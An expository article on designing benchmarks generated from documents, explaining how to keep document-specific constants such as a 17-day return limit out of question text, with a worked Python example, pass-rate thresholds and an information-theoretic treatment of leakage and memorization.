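# Keeping Document-Specific Constants out of the Question Text in Benchmarks Generated from Documents

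## What a benchmark built from documents is meant to measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, used to compare language models. People used to write most of these tasks by hand, but many designers now have a language model write them from existing text, such as a manual, a regulation, a company's rulebook, or the specification of an application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which one program uses another. They give the tasks to other models, usually together with the text. The score should measure how well a model can take in an unfamiliar document and apply it, which is a large part of what companies and public offices want from these systems. Whether it does depends on where the model got its right answers, which nobody can tell from the score alone.

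### From a document to a test item

In *DOCBENCH*, an early and fairly simple case, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 229 PDF files, including annual reports, academic papers and government publications, extracted the contents, and had GPT-4 write questions with answers. Human annotators wrote another 350 pairs, mostly of kinds that GPT-4 had rarely produced. GPT-4 then filtered out questions that were too long or unnatural, and people reviewed the rest. The finished set has 1,102 questions. The pipeline in *YourBench* (2025) needed no human annotation and worked on any documents a user supplied. For under 15 dollars, it rebuilt seven subsets of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and the new versions ranked the tested models in the same order as the originals.

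*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) spells out the usual justification for letting one model write a test for another, which is that the writing model has the easier job. It has the source paragraph and only has to turn it into a question, while the tested model has to produce the answer from the question alone. This justification works well for a test of what models know. In a test of reading, the tested model also gets the document, so the writing model loses much of its advantage and its own answers are less obviously right.

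An item has five parts. In an invented example, the source document is an online shop's long returns policy, which allows customers to send goods back within 17 days of delivery. The number 17 is a document-specific constant, a value that the document fixes and that general knowledge should not supply. A language model receives the policy and writes a task that asks for a function that takes a delivery date and a return date and outputs ACCEPT or REFUSE, according to the time limit in the policy. This description, including the format of the inputs and outputs, is the question text. The same model writes a reference solution, a short program containing the number 17, which the designers keep hidden. Running that program on a few pairs of dates gives the expected outputs, and each input with its expected output is a test case. The grader is the code that runs the tested model's program on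 the same inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, used roughly this layout for the document-based tasks of their benchmark SkillGenBench.

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends writing a reference solution for every task because a known working answer also proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer.

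Grading is harder than it looks. Zou and colleagues had people mark 200 answers from five systems, and the people accepted 90. GPT-4, acting as a grader, accepted 88, but a program that compared each answer with the expected text accepted none. Code presents the same difficulty but has a cleaner solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out that a great many different programs do the same thing, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution is not very informative. They instead ran each program on unit tests (small automatic checks of its output). Benchmarks with hidden test cases follow this approach, and a submitted program normally has to pass all of an item's cases to count as correct.

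### Four places a right answer can come from

Suppose the tested model submits a program containing the number 17 for the returns task, and the program passes. The model may have found the number in the policy, as the designers hope, or in the question text. A careless writer could have put "apply the 17-day limit" in the task description, or added two worked examples, one showing a parcel accepted on day 17 and the other a parcel refused on day 18. A model can then solve the task without opening the policy.

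The answer could also come from parametric memory, which is what a model can recall from its training with no text in front of it. Shops put their returns policies on the web, and developers train models on a great deal of the web. Even without training on this shop's policy, a model could have guessed a limit of 14 or 30 days because those limits are common, which is why the example uses an unusual number.

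The only other possibility is that the model guessed correctly, and the test cases determine how likely that is. The table shows four test cases and the outputs of two programs, each written with a commonly used limit by someone who never looked at the policy.

| Days between delivery and return | Expected output | Program with a 14-day limit | Program with a 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | ACCEPT | ACCEPT | ACCEPT |
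| 17 | ACCEPT | REFUSE | ACCEPT |
| 18 | REFUSE | REFUSE | ACCEPT |
| 44 | REFUSE | REFUSE | REFUSE |

If the only test cases are at 9 and 44 days, both programs pass, and so does any program with a limit from 9 to 43 days. An item can therefore keep its constant out of the question text and still reward a model that was never given it. With cases at 17 and 18 days, the only whole-number limit that passes is 17.

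Only an answer taken from the document shows that the model read it. The grader cannot tell the four cases apart, because the submitted program may be identical in all of them.

Researchers can change what text the model is given. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, borrowed terms from school exams to describe this. In an open-book test the model can use a text that contains the answer, while in a closed-book test it gets only the question. They trained versions of Google's T5 model to answer quiz and search-engine questions closed-book, and the models did better than one might expect. On the quiz set TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 29.1% for a version with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to 50.1% for one with 11 billion, and extra training on names and dates took the best version to 61.6%. *NanoKnow*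 (2026) reports the same pattern in a family of small models. The larger ones remembered more of their training text, and all of them did much better when given a relevant passage, but the relative benefit of the passage shrank as the models grew. So as models improve, a correct open-book answer becomes weaker evidence that the text helped.

Memory also underlies the problem that researchers call contamination. The term usually means that a benchmark's items were in a model's training data, so the score partly reflects recall. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, cite a finding that the accuracy of some popular models fell by up to 13% on a private imitation of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers who exclude the known benchmark files may still train on the items, because other people copy them into new datasets.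 *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) extends the definition to paraphrases, translations and discussions of the items.

For a benchmark built from documents, this is still too narrow. Even if someone writes the returns task today and shows it to no one, a model may already know the 17 days from the shop's website. A checklist for benchmark designers in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) therefore includes checking whether the source materials, and not just the items, were in common training data. YourBench addressed the problem by using more than 7,000 documents published after March 2025. This was a good precaution against the models of the time, but it protects much less against models whose developers gathered their data in 2026.

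### More attempts, more luck

Language models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so researchers often allow several attempts at each task. The most common score is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Chen and colleagues, who took the measure from earlier work by Kulal and others, estimate it by drawing a larger number n of attempts for each task, counting the c that pass, and computing

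$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail, and the symbol in front stands for the average over tasks. If 2 of 10 attempts at a task pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

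Extra attempts also help a model that guesses. Suppose a model can't see the returns policy and on each attempt picks at random from ten plausible limits, one of which is the correct 17 days. Its pass@1 is 10%, its pass@3 is 27% and its pass@10 is 65%. The Anthropic guide describes a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. The guessing model's pass^3 is 0.1%. But pass^k doesn't filter out memorization, because a model that reliably recalls the 17-day limit will pass every time.

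### Why recall is not good enough

It matters to users whether a model reads an answer in the document or recalls it from training when the model cannot have seen the document, as with an employer's internal rules, or when somebody has revised it. If the shop extends its limit from 17 to 21 days, a model that relies on its training instead of the current policy will still apply the old limit and reject a parcel on day 18. The distinction arguably matters less for a fixed, public fact, since the user just wants the right answer.

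The values a model recalls are tied to particular dates, and the model may not know those dates. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 wrong answers by hand and classed 17 of the questions as unanswerable without knowing the time or article they referred to. One of these questions was who is secretary of state for Northern Ireland. The expected answer was Karen Bradley, but the model gave her predecessor, James Brokenshire.

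A recent test on Norwegian law comes closer to the constants in a rulebook. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, asked two fairly small models for amounts, deadlines and similar numbers in force on a given date, closed-book and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On 503 questions, Google's Gemma 4 gave the correct value 23 times and a superseded one 26 times. Borealis 2, a version that the National Library of Norway had trained further, gave the correct value 14 times and a superseded one 25 times. Nearly all the other answers were wrong in other ways. Some of the superseded values could be coincidences, given how many answers were wrong, and larger models would presumably do better. Still, both of these models gave superseded values more often than correct ones.

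Supplying the current text does not fully solve this problem. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about customs rules in Bangladesh, which the government has amended many times since 1969. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with and without the official documents. The best average accuracy was 68.5%, and the models tended to stick with a confident remembered answer even when the authoritative text they were given differed. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in CL-bench, a benchmark of tasks that experts wrote around invented, altered or obscure material. For each of the ten models they tested, all from 2025, more than half of the failed answers had ignored something in the supplied text. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies, so the exact rates are probably out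 of date, but the results show why a benchmark cannot assume that models will use the text they are given.

### An early attempt to shut memory out

Researchers met this problem well before the current generation of models. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) built a large reading test from news articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites. Both sites printed short bullet-point summaries with their articles. Hermann and colleagues replaced one name or term in a bullet point with an X and asked the model to fill it in. This produced about a million questions, but many could be answered without the article. For example, one Daily Mail headline became "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", which a reader who has seen a few of the paper's headlines can complete with "cancer".

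To address this, Hermann and colleagues used software to replace every mention of each person, place or thing with a neutral marker, in both the article and the question. The BBC producer Oisin Tymon, for example, became "ent193". The markers were reshuffled whenever an item was loaded, so nothing a model had learned about ent193 in one article helped it with the next. They concluded that the only strategy left was to use the article.

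In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) agreed that the markers were necessary but thought less of the task that remained. The markers ensured that answers came from the article rather than from memory, but not that finding them took much understanding. A simple classifier with eight kinds of hand-made feature, such as how often a marker occurred and whether the words beside it matched those in the question, got 67.9% of the CNN questions right, more than any of the neural networks in the original paper. The markers also caused problems, because the software made mistakes in linking mentions and occasionally even a person could not work out the answer from the anonymised text.

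*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) revives the idea as a training method, using anonymised text so that models have few facts to recall. The largest model's closed-book accuracy on a set of factual questions dropped from 40.3% to 3.8%.

Designers who work with manuals and regulations can seldom replace the constants in the document with neutral markers, because a returns policy with a marker in place of the number 17 is no use for calculating anything. They generally leave the document as it is and remove the constants only from the question text. This prevents a model from taking the constants from the question instead of the document, but the model may still remember them from training.

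## How the constants are kept out of the question

Keeping constants out of questions is harder when a language model writes hundreds of them than when a person writes one by hand, because the model has the whole document in its input and can copy a constant from it at any point. Designers therefore give the model detailed instructions and check its output. SkillGenBench is the clearest case to study because Zhou and colleagues published the prompts they used for it. They use the phrase "contamination boundary" for the rule that document-specific constants may appear in the source document and the reference solution, but not in the question text or the test inputs.

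In SkillGenBench, one model reads source material and writes a skill, and another model uses the skill to do a task. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent (a model that carries out a job in several steps, using tools) can load for a certain kind of work. Some tasks come from code repositories and others from documents such as manuals, API specifications and technical reports. The contamination boundary applies most clearly to the document tasks.

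### From the document to a finished task

The pipeline begins with a knowledge graph, a list of the things a text mentions and the relations between them. A model picks out the important entries and writes each relation as a subject, a verb and an object, with a short supporting quotation. For a returns policy, one relation might be that club members receive extra return days. Software then groups closely connected entries, and a model summarises each group in two or three sentences. The summaries can bring together rules many pages apart.

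A model uses the summaries and the document to propose scenarios. Each scenario is a tool that someone might really build from the document, such as a compliance checker or a fee calculator. Zhou and colleagues ask for scenarios that combine several sections and involve a calculation or a decision, and they exclude exam-style questions and simple lookups. A scenario must also need rules or data that nobody could guess from common knowledge, so the constants influence the choice of task before any question is written.

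The model then writes the task description, the reference solution and the test cases in one response. This makes them more likely to be consistent, but one misreading of the document can make all three wrong. If the model reads 17 days as 71, the solution will contain 71, the expected outputs will probably match it, and a correct program will then fail the tests.

A strong model, such as GPT-5, attempts each task in two ways. In the closed-book check, which Zhou and colleagues call corpus-free, the model gets only the question text and has to write a program that includes all the necessary constants. In the open-book check, it also gets the document. A task goes back for rewriting if the pass rate is 20% or more in the closed-book check or 50% or more in the open-book check.

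Both of these limits are maximums, so neither ensures that the document helps. Another prompt, for a model that judges each task on eight scales, partly fills this gap but uses different numbers. In that prompt, the ideal open-book pass rate is 10% to 40%, and anything below 10% counts as much too hard. The document gain, which is the open-book pass rate minus the closed-book pass rate, should be at least 10 percentage points. The table applies both sets of numbers to some invented results.

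| Closed-book | Open-book | Under the 20% and 50% limits | Under the judging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | Continues | In the ideal range |
| 5% | 45% | Continues | Above the ideal range |
| 15% | 20% | Continues | Document gain too small |
| 0% | 6% | Continues | Much too hard |
| 25% | 40% | Goes back | High risk of contamination |

Zhou and colleagues presumably set the 50% limit to keep tasks on which a well-written skill could still make a difference. But a good model with the right document ought to succeed, and if GPT-5 usually fails a task even with the document, the task may be demanding or it may be broken. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *GACC-Bench*, which tests how well models shorten a long text while keeping what a later reader will need. They kept a question only if a model with the full text answered it correctly in repeated attempts,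 and they removed it if any of four models answered it correctly from the question alone. Their closed-book check is stricter than a 20% limit with one model, and their open-book check gives more assurance that the text contains the answer.

To find broken tasks, Zhou and colleagues have a model write a reference skill for each remaining task and improve it over several rounds, using feedback from the test cases. A task that still fails with this skill goes back for rewriting. This check is sensible, but it doesn't quite prove that the document is sufficient, because the feedback could add a requirement to the skill that is in the tests but not in the document.

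Finally, human reviewers inspected 678 candidates, including the tasks from code repositories, and kept 187 (27.6%). To be kept, a task needed moderate difficulty, a clear specification, a measurable result, good test coverage, and consistent test cases that did not leak the answer. Reviewers sent repairable tasks back for revision and discarded the rest. The candidates had already been through the automatic checks, so the low acceptance rate suggests that those checks miss many problems. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the other 491 candidates leaked the answer.

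### The instructions for the writing model

In their prompt for writing tasks, Zhou and colleagues ask for a general tool instead of a one-off problem. The question describes what a function called `solve()` does, its input and its output, and refers to the document only in abstract terms, such as "according to the document's threshold". All the document's constants, thresholds, formulas and parameter values go inside `solve()`, and none may appear in the question or the test inputs.

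Test inputs must not contain the constants, even though the tested model never sees the test cases. The program it writes receives the inputs when it runs, and the question describes their fields. If one field contained the shop's time limit, the model could write a program that compares the number of days with that field, without knowing the limit.

Each solution must use at least three constants from different sections of the document, with a comment beside each one citing its section so that a reviewer can trace it. The constants should not be round numbers or common values, because those are easy to guess. The writing model can choose which constants to use but can't change their values, so a regulation full of 30-day deadlines and 10% charges offers few good candidates.

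The instructions also call for at least one case that a naive reading of the rules would get wrong, and at least one combination of rules that gives a surprising result. The output should be a single decision or calculation with at most 15 values, preferably numbers or short codes, because long sentences would test whether a program reproduces somebody's wording. The writing model must also explain why another model could not have learned the answer from its training.

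One instruction works against the ban on constants in test inputs. It requires any input text that `solve()` compares with something, such as a job title or a category name, to match the wording in `solve()` exactly. Otherwise, a correct program can fail because of a missing space, as when the code checks for "Setting Manager" and the input contains "SettingManager". But a label that the document fixes is also a document-specific constant, and this instruction puts it in the test inputs. The damage is probably small, since a label is not much use to a program unless the program's author knows which rule applies to it.

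The writing model may not follow all of these instructions, and the later checks are not well suited to catching violations. None of the judge's eight scales measures whether the question contains a constant. The judge estimates contamination risk from the closed-book pass rate, which would probably rise if a question stated all three constants but might not if it stated only one.

Liu and colleagues check for this more directly. Their prompt bars answer values and decisive conclusions from the question, and a model later checks for leaks and identifies the exact clause responsible. They note that a number in the question is not necessarily a leak if the answer is a different quantity that still depends on the source. For example, a question about the refund on an $80 item includes the price, which is a fact about the case, but the refund still depends on the charges in the shop's policy.

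A simple program could catch the most obvious leaks by searching the question for every number in `solve()`. When Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates for *GSM-Symbolic*, they similarly checked that none of the original values remained in the template text. Such a search would find "17 days" but miss "two weeks and three days", as well as a worked example that reveals the limit indirectly. It would also flag some harmless numbers, so somebody would have to review the results.

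### A worked example

The returns policy from the previous section had only one constant, but two more rules give it enough for this kind of task. Suppose the relevant parts read as follows:

> Section 2. Customers may return goods up to and including 17 days after delivery.
>
> Section 5. We deduct a handling charge of 13% of the price from refunds on opened goods.
>
> Section 7. Club members have 8 extra days to return goods. The extra days do not apply to opened goods.

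A bad question would be:

> A shop accepts returns for up to 17 days and deducts 13% from refunds on opened goods. A customer who is not a club member returns an opened $80 item on day 17. How much does the customer get back?

The answer is $69.60, and anyone can work it out without the policy. The question also describes only one customer, so a program that always outputs 69.60 would be correct.

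A better question describes a function:

> Write a function `solve(input_data)` that decides on returns under the shop's policy. The input has four fields: `days` (whole days since delivery), `price_cents` (a whole number), `opened` (true or false) and `club_member` (true or false). Apply the time limit, charges and membership terms in the policy. Return `decision`, which is "ACCEPT" or "REFUSE", and `refund_cents`, which is 0 for a refused return. Round refunds down to a whole cent.

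The reference solution contains all three constants, each with its section:

```python
def solve(input_data):
    days = input_data["days"]
    price = input_data["price_cents"]
    opened = input_data["opened"]
    member = input_data["club_member"]

    limit = 17                      # Section 2: time limit
    if member and not opened:
        limit += 8                  # Section 7: extra days for members

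    if days > limit:
        return {"decision": "REFUSE", "refund_cents": 0}

    refund = price
    if opened:
        refund = price * (100 - 13) // 100   # Section 5: handling charge
    return {"decision": "ACCEPT", "refund_cents": refund}
```

Three test cases might look like this:

| `days` | `price_cents` | `opened` | `club_member` | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 8000 | true | false | ACCEPT, 6960 |
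| 25 | 8000 | false | true | ACCEPT, 8000 |
| 18 | 8000 | true | true | REFUSE, 0 |

The customer from the bad question is now the first test case. The last case should catch a model that overlooks the exception in Section 7, because that model will give the customer 25 days and accept the return. The set is still too small, because a program that gives members 14 extra days instead of 8 would pass all three cases. A fourth case, with a member returning an unopened item on day 26, would catch that error.

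The better question still includes the exact output codes and the instruction to round down, neither of which is in the policy. Without them, a model could understand the policy perfectly and fail because it returned "REJECT" instead of "REFUSE". *Relic* (2026) allows designers to keep the individual tests secret, but not what a correct program has to do. If a program has to read two file formats, the tests can use any valid file in either format, but they should not include a third format. In a benchmark built from documents, the supplied document is part of the specification, so the question can leave out the 17 days. If the tests require something that is in neither the question nor the document, that requirement is hidden, and failing it is not evidence of how well the model read the document.

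The input fields also hint at the policy's rules. A model that sees `opened` and `club_member` can guess that there are special rules for opened goods and for club members, though not what those rules are. This is hard to avoid because a program can only use facts it receives. A designer could add a few irrelevant fields, such as the colour of the item, so that the model has to find out from the policy which ones matter.

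### The example in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues include a "wrong" question and a "correct" one in their prompt, both about a scheduler that selects numbered "walls" from lists called "threads". The wrong question contains the wall numbers, their ages and a threshold of 10. Zhou and colleagues object that including all the specifics in the question allows only one answer.

The correct version describes a function that takes a list of mandatory walls and a list of threads, each with its walls and a `max_age_threshold` field. The function returns the selected walls for each thread and a `halted` flag. The question then gives three rules: the threshold is specific to the policy excerpt, not global; a noncompliance alert takes precedence over age; and the selection always includes the mandatory walls.

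This fixes the one-off problem but moves the threshold from the question into the test inputs, which the same prompt also forbids. A program can read `max_age_threshold` from each thread and compare it with the ages of the walls, so its author doesn't have to find the threshold in the document.

On a more charitable reading, the threshold varies from case to case, so it is an ordinary fact about the case, like the price of a returned item, and supplying it is not a leak. But then the example contains no hidden constant and illustrates the rule poorly. The main thing it clearly leaves to the document is when to set the `halted` flag. A model might also have to check whether a wall exactly at the threshold counts as too old.

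The example is an abbreviated illustration, not one of the 187 finished tasks, so it is only weak evidence about them. It could still influence them, because the writing model sees it every time it writes a task, and language models often imitate the examples in their prompts. The form the writing model fills in also has a place for abstractly worded rules, with "no specific values". So Zhou and colleagues apparently meant questions to contain rules, but the threshold field looks unintentional.

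### What is left to read when the question contains the rules

If the question already contains the rules, the model has less to learn from the document. The table shows how much this matters for the returns task.

| Version of the question | What the model still needs from the policy |
|---|---|
| Contains the rules and the numbers | Nothing |
| Contains the rules, and the inputs supply the numbers | Nothing |
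| Contains the rules without the numbers | 17 days, 13% and 8 days |
| Refers only to the policy's terms | The three numbers, the rules and the exception for opened goods |

When the question states the rules, the model mostly has to search for values. This can still be difficult, because a long manual may contain dozens of time limits and percentages, and the model has to match each one to the right rule. But unlike a person applying a real policy, it doesn't have to find an exception in Section 7 or work out how that exception combines with Section 2.

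Programming benchmarks provide some evidence on how much a description of the rules can help. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines hints that designers add to tasks so that a model does not fail just because it chose a different function name from the one in the hidden tests. One of its tasks is to add a function that detects a computer's language settings. A short hint gives the function's name, file and arguments. The full hint, which is thirteen times as long, also describes how the function should behave, including which command to run, which settings to prefer and which error to raise.

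On 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software projects, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10.3% without hints, 29.4% with short hints and 72.1% with full hints, which describe the required behaviour. Some of the increase may come from clearer requirements, but the descriptions also contain part of the solution. In another experiment with a different layout, similar descriptions did not help DeepSeek, and GPT 5.6 Luna did worse with them (57.4%) than with short hints (73.5%). Each figure comes from a single run per task. Descriptions of behaviour can therefore spare a model much of the work of solving a task, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

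The failures in SkillGenBench suggest that the rules are at least as difficult as the numbers. Zhou and colleagues classed 44% of the failed answers on tasks from domain documents (which exclude software documentation) as errors about rules or keeping track of a situation, and 37% as errors in numbers or formulas. The model was using a generated skill, which may have introduced some of the errors. Still, if models get rules wrong this often even though the questions are supposed to contain them in abstract form, leaving more of the rules in the document would probably make the test harder.

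The main reason to write the rules out anyway is that documents are often ambiguous. If Section 7 didn't make clear whether the extra days apply to opened goods, two careful readers could write different programs, and only one program would pass. The designer could add the intended reading to the question, or choose a different rule. I see little reason to repeat clear rules in the question, except to test the search for constants on its own.

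*WorkArena++* (2024) comes close to this comparison with matched versions of its tasks. In this benchmark, agents carry out 341 office workflows on ServiceNow, a business software platform. In the L2 version, the agent gets detailed instructions in a chat. In L3, it gets a ticket, as an employee might, and has to find further instructions in the company's knowledge base. The versions also differ in other ways, so a lower score on L3 would not come only from having to look things up.

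*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines a scheduling task from this set that allows at most one hour between consecutive requests. The L2 prompt contains the limit, while in L3 the agent has to get it from a scheduling manual. But the code that checks the schedule uses a limit of 24 hours, and it accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap that Xiao and Cai had prepared. An agent could therefore pass this check without learning the one-hour limit, which defeats the purpose of keeping the limit out of the L3 prompt.

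### Templates that show the numbers

Other benchmarks deal with memorized answers by putting the numbers in the question and changing them. In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K school problems with variables. They specified the values each variable could take and any conditions it had to meet, then generated 50 versions of each problem.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of these templates in full. A cook peels $N_1$ shrimps a minute and sautés $N_2$ shrimps in $T$ minutes, and the question is how long it takes to peel and sauté a given total. The total must be divisible by both $N_1$ and $N_2$. The answer is

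$$\frac{\text{total}}{N_1} + \frac{\text{total}}{N_2} \times T$$

If the cook peels 5 shrimps a minute and each batch of 20 takes 9 minutes, 100 shrimps take 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If the cook peels 10 a minute, they take 55. A model that has memorized the answer to the original problem will get both wrong, unless one of the new answers happens to match it.

*Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, by Hong, Wu and colleagues, uses a similar method to build RV-Bench. Each problem is a small program that picks random values, calculates the answer, and prints the question with those values in it. One program picks two sides of a right triangle and asks for the cosine of an angle. RV-Bench has 230 of these programs and five questions from each, making 1,150. The code produces the expected answers, as `solve()` does in SkillGenBench. But the triangle program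 needs only the two lengths in the question and some geometry, while the returns program needs constants that are in neither the question nor the inputs.

These benchmarks found signs of memorization in models from 2024 and early 2025. For 21 of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the scores on the varied versions. In RV-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 solved all the original problems from a competition mathematics set but only 92.5% of the varied versions, and GPT-4o fell from 83.5% to 76.7%. Harder arithmetic could also cause such a drop, but Hong and colleagues controlled the difficulty of the new numbers and found no significant increase in calculation errors.

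The choice of numbers also matters. When Mondorf and colleagues searched for the values that gave each model the most trouble, performance dropped by up to five times as much as it did with random values. So a random sample of versions can make a model look more reliable than it is. The same is presumably true of the test inputs in a document benchmark.

With enough possible versions, designers can more or less rule out that a model has seen the exact problem before. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, generate puzzles and calculations from sets of more than $10^{15}$ possible instances per task. They assume a training collection of fewer than $10^{12}$ instances, so the chance that it contains a particular new problem is below

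$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{15}} = 10^{-3}$$

or one in a thousand. A model may still have learned the general method, but that is what these benchmarks are meant to test.

None of this requires a document, because the question contains all the numbers and the method is ordinary mathematics that a model should know from training. If someone turned the returns task into such a template, the question would contain a randomly chosen time limit and ask whether the shop accepts a given parcel. A model couldn't pass by remembering the real limit, but it wouldn't have to read the policy either. In SkillGenBench, a model needs the policy unless it can recall or guess the constants. However, the constants are the same for every model tested, so a model that has learned the 17, the 13 and the 8 can use them again.

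A designer can keep the values out of the question and also choose them at random. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of how software agents use memories from earlier sessions, generates random strings only during setup. The strings are never in the public release, so memorizing the release doesn't help with the part of the test that depends on them. This protection fails if the agent can open the reference solution. Random values are also harder to use with a real regulation than with made-up strings, because the regulation's numbers are already public. The designer has to change the number in both the document and the reference solution.

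## What hiding a constant can and cannot guarantee in theory

A perfectly applied contamination boundary guarantees only that someone who knows nothing about returns policies will learn nothing about the 17 days from the question. A model can still remember or guess the number.

### The guarantee as a statement about information

Information theory offers an exact way to write this down. Let $K$ be the document-specific constants, $Q$ the question text and $D$ the source document. A reader's uncertainty about the constants is the entropy

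$$H(K) = -\sum_k p(k)\log_2 p(k)$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability that the reader gives to the value $k$, and the unit is the bit. Sixteen equally likely time limits make 4 bits. The conditional entropy $H(K\mid Q)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader has seen the question. With a perfect boundary,

$$H(K\mid Q) = H(K)$$

Security researchers call a program non-interfering if its visible behaviour reveals nothing about the secrets it handles. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) treats this as the special case of zero information flow. Real benchmark questions fall slightly short of this standard, since an input field called `days` suggests that the hidden constant is a time limit counted in days.

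Memory is a bigger problem, because a model can recall the constant from a question that contains no information about it. Suppose a model remembers the return limits of a thousand shops, and the question names the shop. The name alone contains no information about the limit, and the remembered list alone leaves many candidates, but together they give the answer. If $M$ is the model's memory, $H(K\mid Q)$ can equal $H(K)$ while $H(K\mid Q,M)$ is zero.

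How much information a text contains also depends on the reader's abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. In principle they contain the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to an ordinary reader. Xu and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all the versions of one language model that further training could produce. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, used this measure to work out how hard a dataset is for a given model. Applied to hidden constants, it is

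$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(K\mid Q)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[Q](K)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a predictor from the set, and $f[Q](K)$ is the probability it assigns to the correct constants given the question. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many items, and inf is the lowest such average over all predictors in the set.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the measure to what one text adds to another. For a benchmark built from documents, that is

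$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(D\to K\mid Q)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(K\mid Q)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(K\mid Q,D)$$

or the uncertainty without the document minus the uncertainty with it. Ideally, the constants are very uncertain without the document and almost certain with it.

For a single item, the calculation is a difference of logarithms. Suppose a model gives 17 days a probability of 1/16 when it has only the question, and nearly 1 once it also has the policy. The policy has then supplied about 4 bits. Another model, whose developers trained it on the shop's website, gives 17 days a probability of 15/16 from the question alone, so the policy supplies less than 0.1 bits. Both models received the same question, which did not contain the number. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), a paper on detecting what a model has seen in training, argues more generally that the information gained from a relevant context falls towards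 zero if the model has already learned from the same material.

Xu and colleagues also prove that enlarging the set of predictors cannot increase the uncertainty. Replacing an older model with a newer one does not strictly enlarge the set, but the result is still a reason not to assume that if GPT-5 could not work out a constant, its successors will also fail.

Estimating these quantities properly requires fine-tuning a model with and without the input and reading its probabilities. Outsiders often can't do this with a commercial model, so designers usually compare pass rates instead. The document gain is a reasonable substitute, but it can understate what the document contributed. If a document raises the probability of a correct answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, it supplies 6.6 bits, but the document gain is only about 10 percentage points.

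The measure can also expose shortcuts in the questions. In a hate-speech dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT, a small language model, could use to predict the labels. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same theory to build tests for datasets, and a designer could run one of these tests on question texts without their documents.

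### How likely a lucky guess is

Entropy is an average over all possible values, so it is a poor guide to how easily someone can guess the right one. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, use a more direct measure called vulnerability, the probability that the best single guess is correct. Suppose one model assigns equal probability to 16 time limits, while another assigns 50% to 30 days and spreads the rest evenly over 64 other values. Both distributions have 4 bits of entropy. If these probabilities are accurate, the best guess is right 6.25% of the time for the first model and 50% of the time for the second.

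With several constants, the probabilities multiply, as long as the guesses are independent. If a model can guess three constants with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gets all of them right with probability

$$0.6\times0.3\times0.1=0.018$$

or 1.8%. Over three independent tries, the chance of at least one full success is $1-(1-0.018)^3$, about 5.3%. This is a good reason for requiring at least three constants per task, as Zhou and colleagues do, but the result depends heavily on which constants they are.

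| Chance of getting each constant right | All three right, one try | At least one success in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 | 21.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, plus a 10% chance that the model remembers the whole document | 11.6% | 14.8% |

In the last row, the model either remembers the document on every try or never does. Almost all of its success comes from memory, so adding a fourth or a tenth constant would make guessing harder but would hardly reduce that success.

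Constants are often easier to guess than they look. People who write rules tend to copy deadlines from older rules, and programmers leave time limits and retry counts at their default values. A private company's policy may repeat a minimum set by law, so a model that has never seen the policy can take the number from the law.

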